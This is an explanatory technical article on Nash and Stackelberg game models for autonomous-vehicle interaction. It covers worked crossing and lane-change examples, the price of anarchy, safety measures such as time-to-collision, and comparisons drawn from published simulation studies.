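# Nash and Stackelberg games for autonomous vehicle interaction: adaptability limits and inefficiency in cooperative driving

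## How a meeting of two cars becomes a game

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its classical form in the 1940s, and John Nash extended it in the 1950s to players who decide independently. Drivers in traffic make this kind of decision. A driver joining a motorway chooses a gap based on what the drivers already there will probably do, and those drivers speed up or slow down in response.

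Engineers now apply game theory to autonomous vehicles (AVs), cars in which software makes the driving decisions. A simpler planner predicts where the other cars will be and steers around those positions, without accounting for how the AV's own actions affect them. A game-theoretic planner works out the AV's action and the other car's reaction together, usually with one of two models. In a Nash game, the cars decide as equals. In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one car (the leader) commits to an action first and the other (the follower) responds.

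### Players, actions and costs

To set up a game one names the players, lists the actions open to each, and attaches to every combination of actions a cost for every player. The players here are vehicles. An action may be as coarse as "go" or "yield", or it may be one acceleration out of a short list, or a whole path through the next few seconds. The cost is a number that the planner tries to keep small. (Part of the literature works with payoffs, which planners try to make large. That is the same thing with the sign flipped.)

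Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022), in *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, split the cost of vehicle $i$ into two parts:

$$J_i(\gamma) = J_i^{\text{per}}(\gamma_i) + J_i^{\text{prox}}(\gamma)$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the vehicle's own path and $\gamma$ stands for the paths of all vehicles. The personal cost covers harsh braking, lost time and fuel, and depends only on the vehicle's own motion. The proximity cost depends on the vehicle's distance to others and makes the problem a game, since without it each car could plan alone. Its main condition is that if one car switches to a path that is never farther from the others, no car's proximity cost falls. One version adds nothing when the actual distance $\delta$ is at least a safety distance $\delta_s$, and adds $(\delta_s - \delta)^\alpha$ at every instant when it is smaller, with $\alpha$ above 1 so that the cost rises faster as the cars get closer.

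A working controller gives an idea of the terms in practice. Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, built one for intersections. It adds up three things over the next 1.5 seconds: the squared relative deviation from a desired speed, the squared acceleration, and a penalty for coming near the other car,

$$\tanh\big(\beta\,(d_{\text{safe}} - |\Delta x|)\big) + 1$$

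where $|\Delta x|$ is the distance between the cars' centres and $\beta$ sets how abruptly the penalty switches on. The penalty is almost 0 when the cars are far apart, exactly 1 at the safety distance and close to 2 well inside it. Three weights scale the terms. Such weights are what the literature means by a driving style: a heavy weight on speed makes for an aggressive car, a heavy weight on proximity for a conservative one. The penalty has a ceiling, though, so this controller treats a predicted collision as expensive and no more than that. Zanardi and colleagues make the avoidance of collisions the first priority, ahead of every other cost.

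### Two cars at a crossing

Suppose two cars, A and B, reach an unmarked crossing at the same time, and each can go or yield. The costs below are invented, and each pair lists A's cost first.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | (100, 100) | (0, 8) |
| **A yields** | (3, 0) | (5, 9) |

If both go, they crash. Letting the other through carries a penalty of 3 for A and 8 for B, which might be a loaded lorry that is slow to get moving again. If both wait, each gets a slightly larger penalty than it would for letting the other through.

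A car's best response is the action with the lowest cost to it, given what the other car does. A's best response is to yield if B goes (a cost of 3 instead of 100) and to go if B yields (0 instead of 5). B's best responses are the same, with a cost of 8 instead of 100 if A goes and 0 instead of 9 if A yields.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions from which no vehicle can lower its own cost by changing its action alone. In symbols, with $a$ for A's action and $b$ for B's, the pair $(a^*, b^*)$ is an equilibrium when

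$$J_A(a^*, b^*) \le J_A(a, b^*) \ \text{for every } a, \qquad J_B(a^*, b^*) \le J_B(a^*, b) \ \text{for every } b$$

The table has two equilibria, one where A goes and B yields, and one where A yields and B goes. A crash is not an equilibrium, because either car would do much better by yielding. Both cars waiting is not an equilibrium either, because each would do better by going.

Both are pure equilibria, in which each car picks its action with certainty. The crossing also has a mixed equilibrium, in which A goes with probability 9/101 and B with probability 5/102, and neither car can lower its expected cost by changing its probability of going. The expected costs are about 4.9 for A and 8.9 for B, barely better than standing still, and roughly one meeting in 229 ends in a crash, so this equilibrium seems unsuitable for real cars.

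The game has two pure equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one the cars will play. Each car is better off in the one where it goes. If each planner computes both equilibria and plays its part in the one that is better for its own car, both cars go. *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) describes the same problem on a race track. In one example, each car has three possible paths, and its payoff is its progress along the track, or −1 if the cars collide. One equilibrium gives the front car 0.88 and the rear car 0.81, and the other gives them 0.83 and 0.86. When each car assumes that the equilibrium it prefers will occur, both take the middle path and collide.

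The cars may not reach an equilibrium by adjusting to each other. If both racing cars keep switching to their best responses at the same time, they alternate forever between colliding and both giving way, and A and B at the crossing would do the same. Liniger and Lygeros solve this with a convention fixed before the race, which they call "rules of the road". When there are several equilibria, the cars choose the one with the highest payoff for the front car.

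### Potential games

Another way to settle on one equilibrium is to use costs that make the interaction a potential game. In such a game, when one vehicle changes its action and the others keep theirs, its cost changes by the same amount as a common function called the potential. If the two cars in every pair have the same proximity cost, the potential is the sum of all personal costs plus each pair's proximity cost, counted once.

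Any action pair that minimises the potential is a Nash equilibrium, because if one car could still lower its cost by changing its action alone, that change would also lower the potential, which is already at its minimum. So a finite potential game always has a pure equilibrium, and a planner can find one by minimising the potential. The Nash controller of Kataria and colleagues computes the potential for every combination of the two cars' candidate accelerations and picks the combination with the lowest value. *Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues, 2022) develops the potential-game method for both finite lists of actions and continuous ranges. Zanardi and colleagues also point out that cars are bound to reach an equilibrium if they improve their own actions one at a time rather than all at once.

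The crossing is one unit of cost away from being a potential game. A's cost is 2 higher when both cars wait than when A lets B through, but B's cost is only 1 higher when both wait than when B lets A through, so the shared cost is not the same for both cars. Raising A's cost of letting B through from 3 to 4 removes the mismatch. The potential is then 100 if both go, 13 if both yield, 8 if only A goes and 4 if only B goes, and a planner that minimises it lets B through.

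### Leader and follower

A Stackelberg game removes the ambiguity by fixing an order. For each of its own actions, the leader works out the follower's best response, and then it picks the action that turns out cheapest for itself. With A as leader,

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} J_A\big(a,\, b^*(a)\big), \qquad b^*(a) = \arg\min_{b} J_B(a, b)$$

The resulting pair of actions is the Stackelberg equilibrium. Suppose A leads at the crossing. If A goes, B will yield and A loses 0. If A yields, B will go and A loses 3. So A goes. If B leads, it loses 0 by going and 8 by yielding, so B goes. Each choice of leader therefore gives a different one of the two Nash equilibria, and the leader passes first. Compared with following, leading reduces A's loss by 3 and B's by 8.

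All of this depends on the two cars agreeing on which one leads and which one follows. If both act as leaders, each goes, expecting the other to brake, and they crash at (100, 100). If both act as followers, each yields, expecting the other to go, and they stand still at a total cost of 14. Because nothing has changed when they next decide, they may well stay stopped. Either situation is called role conflict, and Kataria and colleagues produced both with model cars.

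A smaller complication arises when the follower has several best responses that cost it exactly the same. The leader must then assume something about which one it will get. Write $R(a)$ for the set of B's best responses to $a$. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and in the weak one against the leader:

$$\text{strong: } \min_{a} \min_{b \in R(a)} J_A(a,b) \qquad\qquad \text{weak: } \min_{a} \max_{b \in R(a)} J_A(a,b)$$

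The crossing game has no ties. But if going and waiting had the same cost for B after A yielded, A would assign yielding a cost of 3 under the strong rule and 5 under the weak one. A would go in either case, since going has a cost of 0. Liniger and Lygeros use the weak form, as does the lane-change planner in *Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020). Kataria and colleagues state the strong form, but their printed algorithm keeps the first best response in the follower's list, regardless of the leader's cost.

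The assumption about how the follower breaks ties seldom matters. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) restates von Stengel and Zamir's theorem that, for most payoffs, a leader can get as close as it likes to the optimistic value even if the follower does not break ties in its favour. When cars choose from a short list of accelerations, a tie requires two actions to have exactly equal cost, and a tiny change in the weights removes it.

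Researchers disagree about which model suits traffic better. *ALGAMES* (2019), which presents a fast solver for Nash games, argues that Stackelberg solutions can make the leader too aggressive and the follower too passive. At the crossing, for example, the leader can press on because it expects the follower to brake. *Who Plays First?* (2024) argues that Nash games are a poor fit where players decide one after another and do not all have the same information. Both objections seem fair, but they apply to different kinds of meeting, and a planner on the road may not be able to tell which kind it is in.

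### Playing the game again and again

A drive involves many decisions, so planners solve the game over a receding horizon. They plan a few seconds ahead, carry out the first step, and then plan again from the new positions. The controller of Kataria and colleagues predicts 15 steps of a tenth of a second each and holds each candidate acceleration constant throughout. On the model cars, it repeats the calculation 100 times a second.

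Replanning lets a car correct a wrong guess about the other. If B was expected to yield but keeps coming, the next round starts from B's actual speed and position. But each plan covers only a short time, and the best path over a second and a half may end in a place from which no safe path continues. Liniger and Lygeros add constraints that exclude such dead ends in advance.

### What self-interest costs

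The cars so far have been self-interested, meaning that each minimises its own cost and ignores the others' costs. The social cost $C$ measures the result for everybody by adding up all the cars' costs, and the social optimum is the outcome that minimises $C$. At the crossing, the social cost is 200 if both go, 14 if both yield, 8 if A goes and B yields, and 3 if A yields and B goes, so the social optimum is for A to yield and B to go.

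The price of anarchy divides the social cost of the worst Nash equilibrium by that of the social optimum:

$$\text{PoA} = \frac{\max_{\gamma \in \text{NE}} C(\gamma)}{\min_{\gamma} C(\gamma)}$$

The price of anarchy over the two pure equilibria of the crossing is 8/3, or about 2.7. A value of 1 would mean that self-interested driving does no worse than the optimum. Zanardi and colleagues derived upper bounds on this ratio for driving games. The ratio measures only the loss when self-interested cars reach an equilibrium, not how often they fail to reach one. It therefore excludes a crash between two leaders, which is not an equilibrium but has a social cost 67 times the optimum.

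Minimising a potential does not guarantee the social optimum either. The social cost includes each pair's proximity cost twice, once for each car, but the potential includes it only once. A planner that minimises the potential may therefore leave smaller gaps between cars than one that minimises the social cost.

Cooperative driving is driving in which vehicles choose their actions to improve a shared outcome, with or without communication. If A and B both minimise the sum of their costs, A yields, B goes, and the total cost is 3. The basic difficulty in asking for cooperation is that A bears all of this cost, when it would have borne none as a self-interested leader. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) describes non-cooperative and cooperative versions of a lane-change controller. The non-cooperative version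 weighs only the car's own spacing, acceleration, speed and lane switches. The cooperative version sums such terms over all the vehicles, which often improves traffic as a whole but takes more computation and requires the cars to communicate or coordinate.

A continuous scale lies between the two. Lin and Tian describe planners that use social value orientation, an angle $\varphi$ that weights a car's own reward by $\cos\varphi$ and the other car's by $\sin\varphi$. At 0 degrees the car counts only its own reward, at 45 it weights both equally, and at 90 it counts only the other's. In the crossing example, with A as leader, A yields once $8\sin\varphi$ exceeds $3\cos\varphi$, at about 21 degrees. A fairly modest weight on B's reward is enough because B's stake is much larger.

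The standards body SAE uses a narrower term, cooperative driving automation. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) covers cooperation through machine-to-machine communication, in which vehicles and roadside equipment share their state (where a car is) or intent (its planned path), or seek agreement on a plan such as a coordinated merge. The document states that it should not be read as suggesting that automated driving needs such cooperation to be safe.

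### Measures of safety and speed

Comparing planners requires measures that do not come from any one planner's cost function. The obvious one is the number of collisions, but collisions can be rare even in simulation, so researchers also record how close the cars came to colliding.

The smallest gap is the shortest distance between the cars during a run. Kataria and colleagues measure it between the cars' centres of mass, which matters when comparing papers because two full-size cars whose centres are 2 metres apart are touching or nearly so.

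Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speeds. For a car E behind a slower car V in the same lane it is the gap divided by the closing speed,

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{x_V - x_E}{v_E - v_V}$$

with $x$ for position and $v$ for speed. A car doing 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind one doing 10, has a TTC of 4 seconds. Researchers usually report the lowest value in a run. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, a review of such measures, give 1.5 seconds as a common threshold for danger. *AgentDrive* (2026), a set of generated driving scenarios for testing AI models, draws its lines at 1.0 second for a near miss and 0.5 for an unsafe event. Counts of near misses from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the thresholds match.

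The TTC formula gives no value when the car behind is no faster than the car in front, even if the two are 3 metres apart on a motorway, which is a good reason to report the smallest gap as well. The formula also does not apply at a crossing, because the cars are not in one lane. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) handles crossing paths by assuming constant speed and heading, and TTC exists only while the two road users are on a collision course. Salah and colleagues describe a more general version, which predicts the area each vehicle will occupy and takes the earliest moment of overlap. They cite a finding that the one-lane formula can differ from such fuller calculations by about 20%, even for values below 1.5 seconds.

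Another measure for crossings is post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving the shared patch of road and the other entering it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) uses it for intersections and roundabouts and records a collision as zero. Because it can be measured only after the encounter, it can be used to evaluate a planner but not to give it advance warning.

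Safety measures alone would reward a car that never moves. Average speed corrects for this because it falls when both cars wait at the crossing. Kataria and colleagues average the speed of the ego vehicle, the car whose planner is under test, over a whole run. One car's average can rise while the other car's falls.

### Where each model is in use

The most recent surveys match the two models to types of meeting but disagree on some of them. In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) assign Nash games to meetings where cars respond to one another, such as lane merges, turns across oncoming traffic and roundabouts. They find Stackelberg games more natural where the order of commitment is clear, for instance when an AV starts a manoeuvre and a human driver reacts to it. Lin and Tian associate Nash games with highway driving and Stackelberg games with overtaking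 on race tracks. For entry ramps they list both Stackelberg games and Bayesian games, in which a car holds probabilities about what kind of driver it faces. Unlike Hu and colleagues, they assign roundabouts to Stackelberg games, although several of the roundabout studies they describe look for Nash equilibria. Road layout evidently does not determine the choice of model, and some planners use both. In *Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Autonomous Driving Decision Making*, Zhang and Luo describe a 2019 planner by Fisac and colleagues that uses a leader-follower game over a long horizon with simplified dynamics and searches for a Nash equilibrium over a short one. According to Hu and colleagues, Nash games assume very rational players and are hard to solve when actions are continuous, while a Stackelberg planner is limited by the accuracy of its model of the follower, including how slowly a person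 reacts. They also note that researchers still evaluate cooperative and multi-vehicle driving mostly in simulation, on curated benchmarks and on recorded data.

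## A lane change solved both ways

At the crossing, the cars only had to settle who goes first. A car changing lanes on a motorway also has to choose a gap and an acceleration, and the driver next to it may speed up to close the gap. *Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020), by Peng Hang, Chen Lv and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, solves this problem as a Nash game and then as a Stackelberg game with the same cost functions.

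The ego car, in the middle of three lanes, comes up behind a slower car. It chooses a lane action $\sigma$ (−1 to move left, 0 to stay, 1 to move right) and an acceleration between fixed limits. The neighbour in the lane it wants to enter can only speed up or slow down. If the ego car has a neighbour on each side, the planner solves a separate two-car game for each side and uses the solution with the lower value of the ego car's cost function. A separate module then steers the car along a collision-free path.

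### What the ego car minimises

The ego car's cost is a weighted sum of safety, comfort and efficiency:

$$J_E = w_s J_{\text{safety}} + w_c J_{\text{comfort}} + w_e J_{\text{efficiency}}$$

The safety term looks at the car ahead if the ego car stays in its lane, and at the neighbour if it changes lanes. In both cases it has the form

$$\kappa_v\,\lambda\,(\Delta v)^2 + \frac{\kappa_s}{(\Delta s)^2 + \varepsilon}$$

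where $\Delta v$ is the difference in speed, $\Delta s$ is the gap less an allowance for the length of a car, $\kappa_v$ and $\kappa_s$ are weights, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The switch $\lambda$ is 1 when the car behind is the faster one and 0 otherwise, so a difference in speed costs something only if it closes the gap. (For a lane change, the formula takes for granted that the ego car ends up in front. If it drops in behind a faster neighbour, the term penalises a gap that is growing.)

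The comfort cost is the squared forward acceleration, plus the squared sideways acceleration during a lane change. The efficiency cost is the squared difference between the car's speed and a target, which is the lower of the speed limit and the speed of the car ahead. Under this definition, a car that matches the speed of a slow car ahead has no efficiency cost, which seems an odd way to motivate overtaking. The neighbour's cost has the same three parts, and during a lane change its safety cost equals the ego car's.

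The three driving styles differ mainly in their weights. An aggressive car puts 10% on safety, 10% on comfort and 80% on efficiency. A normal car uses 50%, 30% and 20%, and a conservative car 70%, 20% and 10%. To characterise the styles, the group analysed NGSIM recordings of vehicle movements on the American freeways I-80 and US-101. Aggressive drivers drove faster, accelerated harder and left shorter time gaps to the car ahead, while conservative drivers did the opposite. The recordings support that ordering, but the percentages come from earlier papers, so the 80% is not a measurement of real drivers.

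### The two solutions side by side

Write $e$ for the ego car's choice of lane and acceleration, and $n$ for the neighbour's acceleration. The Nash solution is a pair of mutual best responses:

$$e^* = \arg\min_{e} J_E(e, n^*), \qquad n^* = \arg\min_{n} J_N(e^*, n)$$

In the Stackelberg solution the ego car leads:

$$e^* = \arg\min_{e}\ \max_{n \in R(e)} J_E(e, n), \qquad R(e) = \arg\min_{n} J_N(e, n)$$

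In the Nash formula, the ego car compares its options assuming the neighbour's acceleration is fixed. As the Stackelberg leader, it can consider that a firm move might make the neighbour ease off.

A small example from the same group shows the difference. Hang, Lv and colleagues (2020), in *An Integrated Framework of Decision Making and Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, gave these illustrative costs for a car stuck behind a bus, with the ego car's cost first:

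| | Neighbour accelerates | Neighbour slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego car changes lane** | (1, 6) | (3, 4) |
| **Ego car stays** | (2, 3) | (4, 5) |

If the ego car changes lane, the neighbour does better by slowing down, and the ego car's cost is 3. If the ego car stays, the neighbour accelerates, and the ego car's cost is 2. As leader, the ego car therefore stays, and the result is (2, 3).

They did not work out the Nash solution, but it follows from the table. Changing lane is cheaper for the ego car whatever the neighbour does (1 instead of 2, or 3 instead of 4), so it changes lane, the neighbour slows down, and the result is (3, 4). Both cars do worse than in the Stackelberg solution. The ego car gets the better result only by committing itself to stay, because once the neighbour has accelerated, it would prefer to change lane after all. (The numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously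 as traffic. The ego car's lowest cost comes from moving over while its neighbour accelerates.)

The "max" in the Stackelberg formula is the weak tie-break rule, and it can change the leader's choice in this table. Suppose slowing down for the ego car cost the neighbour 6 instead of 4. The neighbour would then be indifferent between its two replies to a lane change, which cost the ego car 1 and 3. An optimistic leader expects a cost of 1 and changes lane. With the max, the leader assumes a cost of 3 and stays in its lane, where its cost is a guaranteed 2.

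The max gives no protection if the neighbour chooses an action outside $R(e)$, whether from inattention or because the planner models its driving style incorrectly. The max probably had little effect on the tests, since exact ties are rare.

### Merging and overtaking

The group ran two tests in MATLAB-Simulink, a simulation program. In the merging test, the ego car's lane is about to end. It starts at 20 metres per second, 2 metres ahead of a neighbour on the left doing 15. The first four columns of figures describe the moment when the ego car decides to change lane, and the costs are the ego car's own:

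| Style and model | Time (s) | Gap (m) | Ego speed (m/s) | Neighbour speed (m/s) | Safety cost | Comfort cost | Efficiency cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, Nash | 2.24 | 13.77 | 24.15 | 18.66 | 776 | 365 | 114 |
| Aggressive, Stackelberg | 2.72 | 16.46 | 24.83 | 19.17 | 428 | 231 | 79 |
| Normal, Nash | 5.04 | 18.06 | 23.25 | 20.76 | 153 | 183 | 275 |
| Normal, Stackelberg | 5.36 | 18.86 | 23.40 | 20.91 | 119 | 147 | 215 |
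| Conservative, Nash | 7.00 | −1.37 | 17.03 | 21.49 | 63 | 105 | 394 |
| Conservative, Stackelberg | 7.18 | −1.99 | 11.07 | 21.52 | 50 | 104 | 329 |

A negative gap means the neighbour is in front. The aggressive and normal cars speed up and merge ahead of it, and the conservative car slows down and lets it pass.

Under the normal style, the Stackelberg planner's costs are lower by 22% for safety, 20% for comfort and 22% for efficiency. The paper's headline result, a reduction of over 20%, is based on these figures. The three costs together fall by 21%, with or without the style's weights. The aggressive car gains most on safety, where its cost falls by 45%, while the conservative car's comfort cost hardly changes.

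Only the ratios between these costs are usable. The original table multiplies the figures by 100,000, and because the efficiency term is a squared speed difference, a value of 275 would mean the car was more than 5,000 metres per second off its target speed. The 20% is also hard to see in the car's movements. At the moment of decision, the normal Stackelberg car has 80 centimetres more room than the Nash car and is 0.15 metres per second faster. The largest physical difference in the table is that the conservative Stackelberg car decides to merge at 11 metres per second (40 km/h), next to a car travelling almost twice as fast, which a driver might not welcome. That neighbouring car is the only other one in the test, so no car approaches from behind.

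In the overtaking test, the ego car travels at 20 metres per second on a curved three-lane road, 50 metres behind a car travelling at 15. The neighbouring cars on the left and right travel at 15 and 13. Aggressive and normal ego cars overtake on the left under both the Nash and Stackelberg models, and conservative ones stay in their lane. The normal car decides after 3.90 seconds under Nash and 4.20 under Stackelberg, with gaps to the left neighbour of 25.53 and 26.20 metres and speeds of 23.43 and 23.44 metres per second. Its safety cost is 31% lower under Stackelberg than under Nash, and its efficiency cost is 27% lower. The paper reports a 34% reduction in the comfort cost, but the values in its table, 191 under Nash and 142 under Stackelberg, give 26%.

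### Whose gain it is

The group published these costs only for the ego car, and the neighbour's speed is a poor substitute for its costs. In the normal merge the neighbour is 0.15 metres per second faster under Stackelberg, but the ego car also decides a third of a second later, while the neighbour is still speeding up. Part of the safety gain should reach the neighbour, since the model gives both cars the same safety cost during a lane change. The tables do not show whether the neighbour loses more in comfort and time than it gains in safety.

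Some gain for the leader was to be expected. *Game Theory in Formula 1* (2025) explains that a Nash solution puts an upper bound on the leader's cost in the corresponding Stackelberg game. The leader can always commit to its Nash action, to which the follower's Nash action is a best response, and will choose something else only if that lowers its cost. This assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour and responds as predicted, and it applies to a single game, not to a drive with constant replanning. The tests therefore show how large the leader's advantage was in two situations, but they are weak evidence that Stackelberg games produce better driving.

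The same paper calls a Stackelberg solution dominant if both the leader and the follower do better than in the Nash equilibrium. The bus example meets this condition because both cars' costs fall by 1. Showing that the lane-change planner meets it would also require the neighbour's costs.

### When leading becomes pushing

In *ALGAMES*, Simon Le Cleac'h, Mac Schwager and Zachary Manchester objected to aggressive leaders and passive followers in open-loop play, where each car fixes its whole sequence of controls at the start. If each car's cost depends only on its own path, and the cars affect each other only through the rule that they must not collide, the leader can ignore that rule because the follower has to obey it whatever the leader does. In their illustration, a slow leader cuts in front of a fast follower, which then has to avoid a collision.

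The lane-change planner doesn't fit this description exactly. It penalises the leader for small gaps and for a neighbour closing in from behind, which gives the leader its own incentive to leave room. In the merging test, the aggressive and normal leaders waited longer than their Nash counterparts and took larger gaps. The objection applies more strongly to planners that treat collisions purely as a constraint. Le Cleac'h and his colleagues supported it with an example and their impression that Nash play looked more natural. Their measurements compare solvers for Nash games.

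Solving an open-loop Stackelberg plan afresh at every step lets the leader respond to whatever the follower does, but it does not always match a true feedback solution, in which the cars' actions depend on the current state. *The computation of approximate feedback Stackelberg equilibria* (2024) gives an example in which the two methods lead to quite different paths, even when nothing disturbs the cars.

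Cinar and Laine (2024), in *Does bilevel optimization result in more competitive racing behavior?*, measured how acting as the Stackelberg leader affects safety. Bilevel optimisation solves a Stackelberg game by nesting the follower's problem inside the leader's. They simulated two cars racing on a straight track 4 metres wide. Each car planned one second ahead as a leader, as a follower, as a Nash player, or by assuming that the other car would keep its speed. The car behind was responsible for avoiding a collision. For each pairing, Cinar and Laine ran 2,000 random starts of up to 50 steps and counted the steps until a car left the track or the two collided.

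| Pairing | Mean steps before a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Leader and leader | 21.0 |
| Leader and Nash | 29.4 |
| Leader and follower | 34.5 |
| Nash and Nash | 39.8 |
| Follower and Nash | 44.3 |
| Both assume constant speed | 45.0 |
| Follower and follower | 47.5 |

Playing leader was the most dangerous choice against every kind of opponent. Even when the two cars agreed on which would lead, they didn't last as long as two Nash players. Two cars that used no game theory lasted longer than the Nash pair.

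The leader did gain in competitive terms, and its mean cost against a follower was the lowest of any pairing. The follower's loss comes largely from the way cost is defined, since each car's cost rises with the other's speed advantage. Ordinary drivers don't want to be faster than their neighbours in this way, and the step counts don't measure how often a merging car would crash. But the counts do show that the leader's cost can fall while the pair becomes less safe, which is a good reason not to rely on the ego car's costs alone.

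### Later tests on recorded traffic

The 2020 comparison used two invented scenes with fixed starting positions. Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2023), in *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control*, compared Nash and Stackelberg planners in 100 scenes from INTERACTION, a collection of recorded traffic. In each scene, the ego car has to merge from a ramp before its lane ends. They ran every scene for 4 seconds in two ways, with the other cars either repeating their recorded movements regardless of the ego car or reacting according to a standard car-following model.

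In the replayed scenes, where the other cars did not react, the Nash planner had no collisions and the Stackelberg planner had one. In the reactive scenes, neither had any. The Stackelberg planner got slightly further into the new lane, with 1.13 metres left to cover compared with the Nash planner's 1.20 in the replayed scenes, and 0.97 compared with 1.07 in the reactive ones. Comfort was about the same. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collision to the Stackelberg planner's tendency to rely on the other car's cooperation. That agrees with the concern about aggressive leaders, but one collision in 100 scenes is weak evidence, and a replayed car cannot brake even where a real driver would.

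How a planner computes its equilibrium seems to matter more than the choice of equilibrium. Of two other Nash planners in the same test, the one built on a potential game collided in 6 of the replayed scenes, and the one built on repeated approximations of the cars' paths collided in 5.

The planner that Zhang and colleagues recommend accounts for several equilibria that the other car may be following. It plans a shared first stretch that is safe under all of them, with a separate continuation for each. It had no collisions in either set of runs. In one scene, a car in the target lane slowed for a second, as if to yield, and then sped up. The recommended planner's lowest time-to-collision was 4.10 seconds, compared with 2.50 seconds for the plain Nash planner. A planner that always predicted yielding had a collision.

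More recent lane-change studies have tested Stackelberg planners on recorded traffic without comparing them to a Nash planner. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Game Theory-based Lane Change Decision Model for Autonomous Vehicles*, took lane changes with potential conflicts from recordings of everyday driving in Shanghai and replaced the car changing lanes with a simulated AV. The AV completed its lane changes and reduced the conflicts somewhat compared with the human drivers. Zhang, Kulcsár and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Decision Making and Trajectory Planning*, used scenes from highD, a set of recordings from German motorways. Their planner still treats the AV as the leader, but it returns the AV to its original lane if the other driver does not respond as a rational follower would.

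## A lane change when the other car's driving style is misjudged

A Stackelberg leader chooses its action by predicting the follower's reply, which depends on the follower's cost function. On the road, the leader can observe only how the other car moves and has to guess whether its driver is aggressive, normal or conservative. Deng, Khajepour and colleagues criticise the planner of Hang and colleagues because it cannot identify the other driver's style during the drive.

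In *Impact of Sharing Driving Attitude Information*, Liu, Masoud and Zhu simulated lane changes in which one car misjudges the other's driving style. They wanted to find out whether cars should tell each other how aggressively they drive.

### The game and its payoffs

Car 1 wants to move into the next lane, behind car A and ahead of car 2. Car 1 is the leader, which means it decides first and need not be physically in front. It chooses whether to change lane and its position along the road at the end of a ten-second plan. Car 2 is the follower and can only speed up or slow down. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (Yoo and Langari, 2020) gives the usual reason for this order, which is that the driver who wants to change lane starts the chain of decisions, and the others then make room or close the gap.

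Each car has an aggressiveness factor $q$ between −3 (most conservative) and 3 (most aggressive). As $q$ rises from one end to the other, the time gap a car prefers shrinks from 3 seconds to 1, and its sideways speed in a lane change goes from 0.5 to 1.75 metres per second. The factor also sets a weight $\beta$ in the payoff, which each car tries to make large:

$$U = f\,\big[(1-\beta)\,U_{\text{safety}} + \beta\,U_{\text{space}} + 1\big] - 1, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-q}}$$

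The safety payoff grows with the smallest time gap to another car, up to the preferred gap. The space payoff represents a driver's wish to keep their place in the queue and not let others in ahead. The factor $f$ is 1 for a perfectly smooth ride and falls towards 0 as the ride gets jerkier. The weight $\beta$ is about 0.05 for the most conservative car, 0.5 at $q = 0$ and 0.95 for the most aggressive.

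Each car solves the whole game separately, using its own $q$ and its guess of the other car's. It receives the other car's position and speed 0.7 seconds late, follows its plan for 0.7 seconds and then solves the game again. The follower also needs a guess, because crossing into the lane takes 2 to 7 seconds and the follower has to anticipate what the leader will do next.

### What a wrong guess does

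Liu and colleagues first solved a simplified game without limits on safety or vehicle mechanics, and with $f$ close to 1. Write $T_1$ and $T_2$ for the two cars' preferred gaps. If the leader changes lane, the follower drives as close behind it as possible when

$$\frac{\beta_2}{6} \ge \frac{1-\beta_2}{T_2}$$

and otherwise keeps a gap of at least $T_2$. Let $g$ be the gap the leader expects, which is the minimum possible gap in the first case and $T_2$ in the second. The leader then compares two payoffs:

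$$\text{change: } (1-\beta_1)\min\!\Big(\frac{2g}{T_1}-1,\,1\Big) + \beta_1\frac{g}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{stay: } (1-\beta_1) + \beta_1\Big(\frac{2g}{3}-1\Big)$$

(The paper's table of payoffs has these two the other way round, but its condition for changing lane only makes sense with this assignment.)

In this example, the leader has $q_1 = 0$, which gives a $\beta_1$ of 0.5 and a preferred gap of 2 seconds. The minimum gap is 0.5 seconds. The follower is either aggressive, with $q_2 = 2$, or conservative, with $q_2 = -2$. If it is aggressive, the two sides of the follower's condition are 0.147 and 0.089, so it narrows the gap. If it is conservative, they are 0.020 and 0.330, so it keeps its preferred gap of 2.67 seconds.

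| Follower | Gap behind the leader after a lane change | Leader's payoff for changing | Leader's payoff for staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.5 s | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| Conservative | 2.67 s | 0.94 | 0.89 |

A leader that judges the follower correctly stays in its lane if the follower is aggressive and changes lanes if the follower is conservative. If it mistakes an aggressive follower for a conservative one, it expects a gap of 2.67 seconds and changes lanes because the expected payoff is 0.94, compared with 0.89 for staying. The follower then closes the gap to 0.5 seconds, a quarter of what the leader prefers. At 80 km/h, the distance between the fronts of the two cars is 11 metres instead of the expected 59, and the leader's own length takes up about 5 of those 11. The leader's actual payoff is −0.17, whereas staying would have given it 0.17.

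In the opposite error, the leader wrongly expects a conservative follower to close the gap. It compares a payoff of −0.17 for changing lanes with 0.17 for staying, and stays in its lane. The follower would have left a gap of 2.67 seconds, so the leader waits unnecessarily. Even if the leader is otherwise well placed, its payoff is 0.89 instead of 0.94.

The first error lowers the leader's payoff by 0.33 and the second by only 0.06, but the difference depends heavily on the payoff function, which contains no reward for reaching the other lane. For a car whose lane is about to end, waiting would be far worse.

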